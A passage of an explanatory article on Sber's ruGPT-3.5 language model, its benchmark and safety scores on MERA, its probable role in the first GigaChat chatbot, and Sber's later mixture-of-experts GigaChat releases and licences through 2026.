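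Sber promoted GigaChat mainly for its fluent Russian, but fluency counted for little in these scores. MERA measures it only in ruDetox, a task in which models rewrite rude messages politely, and ruDetox does not count towards the total score. In January, an automatic classifier scored the naturalness of ruGPT-3.5's rewrites at 0.704 out of 1. MT-Bench and Gusev's comparison come closer to testing fluency because the judges saw whole answers, but the judges also considered whether those answers were correct and useful.

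### Safety

One of MERA's ethics tasks tests whether a model can recognise honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. It presents a question with two possible replies and checks whether the model gives the better one a higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. In MERA's January test, ruGPT-3.5 scored 0.475 for honest, 0.475 for helpful and 0.466 for harmless. In September, the scores were 0.459, 0.475 and 0.483. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.803, 0.831 and 0.948.

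ruGPT-3.5 could not tell good replies from bad ones. Its scores were slightly below 0.5, but with only 178 questions in the task, that does not mean it preferred the bad ones. On another task, recognising hate speech, it and six other models all scored 54.3% in January, probably because all seven gave the same answer to every question. These tests do not measure how often the model would itself write something harmful or false.

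In its description of the model, ai-forever reports no safety tuning or risk evaluation. The two filters it describes removed duplicates and junk from the training text, but neither could recognise abuse or dangerous instructions. Sber may have done further checks without publishing them. A company building a product on ruGPT-3.5 would have had to do its own safety testing, though the MIT licence did not require any.

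## How much of GigaChat was ruGPT-3.5?

ruGPT-3.5 was very probably the language model behind GigaChat when Sber launched the chatbot in April 2023. By late November, Sber had announced a version built on a larger model. It never included its own tuning of ruGPT-3.5 in the open release, so outsiders can only estimate how much of the first GigaChat came from the base model.

### Three descriptions of the model's role

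When GigaChat launched, www1.ru described ruGPT-3.5 as part of NeONKA (NEural Omnimodal Network with Knowledge-Awareness), Sber's name for the set of models behind the chatbot. When Sber released the model openly in July, prog.world wrote that it "formed the basis" of GigaChat. MERA's September 2024 entry says Sber used the model to train the "first version of GigaChat".

The April description is the weakest claim, since one part of a system may contribute most of its abilities or very few. "Formed the basis" is stronger because it implies that GigaChat's command of language came from ruGPT-3.5. However, the phrase comes from a translated news summary, and Sber may have put it differently. MERA's description covers only the first version and doesn't give the date when Sber replaced it.

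"Used to train" is also vague. It most likely means that Sber trained ruGPT-3.5's parameters further on example requests and answers. It could also mean that Sber only used ruGPT-3.5 to write or select training text for another model. That is less likely, because Sber presented ruGPT-3.5 at the launch as a working part of the system.

### What was NeONKA?

Russian Search News called NeONKA an ensemble, meaning several models that work together. It held conversations, wrote texts and answered factual questions, and GigaChat also had a built-in image generator, Sber's Kandinsky 2.1. ruGPT-3.5 produces only text, so some part of the system, perhaps the tuned language model or a separate program, must have recognised requests for pictures and passed a description to Kandinsky. Neither news report explains which part did this, or what "Knowledge-Awareness" meant in practice.

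Two Sber teams, SberDevices and Sber AI, developed GigaChat with support from AIRI, the research institute that also took part in the Kosenko study. According to Russian Search News, they trained it on the supercomputer Christofari Neo. That may apply only to the later stages of training, since Sber first trained ruGPT-3.5 on V100 cards, the type in the original Christofari.

German Gref, the head of Sberbank, called GigaChat "unique in its open architecture" and contrasted it with closed foreign rivals. This was an exaggeration, since GigaChat was in a closed test at the time and Sber had promised to open only ruGPT-3.5. Later in 2023, Gusev wrote in the article that prog.world copied that neither GigaChat nor YandexGPT was open and that only Sber's 13-billion-parameter base model was available.

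### How much did Sber's own tuning add?

One way to estimate this is to compare GigaChat with versions of ruGPT-3.5 that other developers tuned. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, GigaChat scored 0.8 points higher than the better of the two versions that Kosenko and colleagues tuned. If GigaChat still ran on ruGPT-3.5 when it was tested, Sber's private work added those 0.8 points.

That is a modest gain. Switching from the researchers' commercial dataset to Saiga's raised ruGPT-3.5's score by 1.05 points, so better examples alone could explain Sber's lead. GigaChat was still about four points behind ChatGPT.

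Gusev's results suggest a much larger gain. His GigaSaiga lost most of its comparisons with the model behind ChatGPT, yet he rated GigaChat as equal to ChatGPT. If that rating was right, Sber's tuning had closed nearly the whole gap. But he doubted it himself and did not publish the scores behind it, so the MT-Bench result is better evidence.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning. Kosenko and colleagues could download ruGPT-3.5 but could only send questions to GigaChat and read the replies. Sber may have switched to a newer base model or used other parts of NeONKA to improve the answers. It may also have adjusted all the parameters, whereas the public versions used LoRA. A filter that blocked some topics would instead have lowered GigaChat's score.

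### The move to larger models

Sber announced an updated GigaChat on 23 November 2023 at AI Journey, its annual conference. TASS's *Sber announces new version of GigaChat service* attributed the improvement to "a new LLM", or large language model. Sber's developers compared answers from the old and new models and found an improvement of 23% overall and 25% for factual information.

The new model had 29 billion parameters, according to HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat's Erudition*. Sber tested it on the social studies paper of the Unified State Exam, which Russian students take at the end of school. HSE experts marked its answers and gave it 67 points. The average for students in 2023 was 56.4, and the minimum for applying to university was 45.

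ruGPT-3.5 has 13 billion parameters, so a model with 29 billion cannot be ruGPT-3.5 itself, although developers can enlarge an existing model by adding layers and training it further. Neither TASS nor HSE University explains how Sber made the 29-billion model. The announcement came eleven weeks after Sber opened GigaChat to the public. If Sber switched everyone over immediately, the public used a chatbot based on ruGPT-3.5 only for those eleven weeks.

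Sber's next models used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters process each token. MERA's entry for GigaChat Pro lists 13 billion active parameters, and its entry for GigaChat, a smaller model, lists 3 billion. GigaChat Pro's figure matches the size of ruGPT-3.5, but probably by chance, since ruGPT-3.5 uses all 13 billion of its parameters for every token, while GigaChat Pro has additional parameters that remain idle. Both entries give a context length of 32,000 tokens, about 16 times that of ruGPT-3.5. Sber kept these models closed, as it did GigaChat MAX, then the largest in the family.

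### The 2025 paper

Sber's paper *GigaChat Family* describes GigaChat-A3B, which the company also released openly. The model has 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for each token.

In most of its layers, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single feed-forward step of ruGPT-3.5. A router, another small network, scores the experts for each token and selects a few of them. The layer then combines their results:

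output(x) = S(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the row of numbers representing the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of a selected expert, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it. S(x) is the contribution of the shared experts, which process every token. GigaChat-A3B has 64 experts for the router to choose from and two shared ones, so it can store a lot of knowledge without using all its parameters for every token. In the team's experiments, this design trained twice as fast as an ordinary model of similar size and took 40% less time to respond.

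GigaChat-A3B performs about a quarter as many calculations per token as ruGPT-3.5, but Sber trained it on far more text. The paper gives a total of 9.5 trillion tokens, more than ten times the highest estimate for the first stage of ruGPT-3.5. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training GigaChat-A3B took about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, roughly 3 to 20 times as many as that first stage.

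Sber's figures are inconsistent, as they were for ruGPT-3.5. The paper describes "8k" training steps of about 16 million tokens each, which is only 0.13 trillion tokens. The step count is probably wrong, because the paper's breakdown by type of text adds up to about 8.3 trillion.

Nearly 64% of the web text was English and about 26% was Russian. The Russian portion came to more than a trillion tokens, several times as much as ruGPT-3.5's 300 gigabytes of training data could have contained. LLaMA-2 had already outperformed ruGPT-3.5 in Russian after training mainly on English, which makes the large share of English less surprising in a model for Russian speakers.

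The paper says Sber built the GigaChat family "from scratch". If so, these models contain no parameters from ruGPT-3.5. The new tokenizer also makes direct reuse unlikely, because a model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and these rows no longer match when the vocabulary changes. Developers can transfer some of the rows to a new tokenizer, but Sber does not report doing so.

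"From scratch" refers to the training, not necessarily the software. *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, which Sber published under its newer Hugging Face account, ai-sage, includes model code named after the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sber had similarly used GPT-2's code for ruGPT-3.5.

The paper also calls the mixture-of-experts design the "initial version" of the GigaChat family, while MERA says ruGPT-3.5 had a role in the "first version of GigaChat". Both can be true if the paper counts the family from the newer models and leaves out the 2023 chatbot. In its review of earlier work, the paper names ruGPT-3.5 among the latest Russian generative models and calls its results "subpar", but doesn't mention any link to GigaChat. Some of Sber's experience did carry over, since Alena Fenogenova, who worked on mGPT and led the work on MERA, also coordinated the research for the GigaChat paper.

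Sber released both the base and tuned versions of GigaChat-A3B, so the effect of its private work is easier to measure than it was in 2023. On MERA, the total score rose from 0.422 for the base model to 0.512 for the tuned one, and the score for recognising harmless replies rose from 0.552 to 0.759. Sber later released a version also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which had a total score of 0.511.

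For the first tuned version, Sber used about 250,000 examples, almost the same number as Kosenko and colleagues assembled in 2023. Kosenko's group relied largely on machine translation, while Sber had professional trainers write dialogues and choose the best answers. The gain on MERA does not show how much tuning helped the first GigaChat, which had a much weaker base model and may have had different training data.

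### What Sber opens now

Sber published the tuned 20-billion-parameter model around December 2024, about a year and a half after ruGPT-3.5. Since then, Sber has regularly released assistants along with base models. The table compares its main releases.

| Announced or published | Model | Total parameters | Active per token | What Sber opened | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | ruGPT-3.5 | 13 billion | 13 billion | Base model | MIT |
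| From about December 2024 | GigaChat-A3B | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | Base model and two tuned versions | MIT |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Lightning | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | Base and tuned models | MIT |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 702 billion | 36 billion | Preview, with training still under way | MIT |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion | 28 billion | Base model, tuned model and training checkpoints | Open source |
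| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 | 708 billion | 41 billion | Base model, tuned model and training checkpoints | MIT |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 37B | 37 billion | 4 billion | Tuned model | Non-commercial |

Sber has also become more specific about its reasons. In 2023 it spoke only of helping the open-source community and the development of AI. In November 2025 Andrey Belevtsev, its head of technology, described the open models as a foundation for the whole country, according to IT Brief UK's *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (2025). He said that a bank or a startup could run them on its own machines and tune them on sensitive data without showing that data to anyone, which he called "genuine technological sovereignty".

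Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026 and meant it for developers abroad as well. *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Anton Frolov, Sber's head of generative AI, as hoping that it would support products and research "far beyond Sber". ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5* lists the finished assistant, the base model and a set of checkpoints, which are copies saved during training that researchers can use to study how a model's abilities develop. Sber released no such checkpoints with ruGPT-3.5.

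The training data is still mostly private. *GigaChat Family* acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the proprietary models' results because Sber keeps their training and tuning datasets closed. The paper lists three open models and some code among its contributions, but no dataset. A company can now download a finished GigaChat assistant but still cannot see the examples used to tune it.

GigaChat 4, the largest open release, can take in just over a million tokens at once, about 500 times as many as ruGPT-3.5. Reports disagree on how it handles such long texts. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, says it uses Sber's own design with linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a running summary. Antipov's *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (2026) says it uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which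 picks out the most relevant earlier passages.

Few small companies could run GigaChat 4 themselves. Antipov reports that Sber's example setup uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 cards each, while the 37-billion-parameter version runs on a single H100. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* that the smaller model's licence allows only personal research and hobby use, so a small firm cannot build a product on it as it could with ruGPT-3.5 in 2023. Among Sber's newer models, GigaChat 3 Lightning is a more practical choice because it is smaller than ruGPT-3.5, already tuned and available under the MIT licence.
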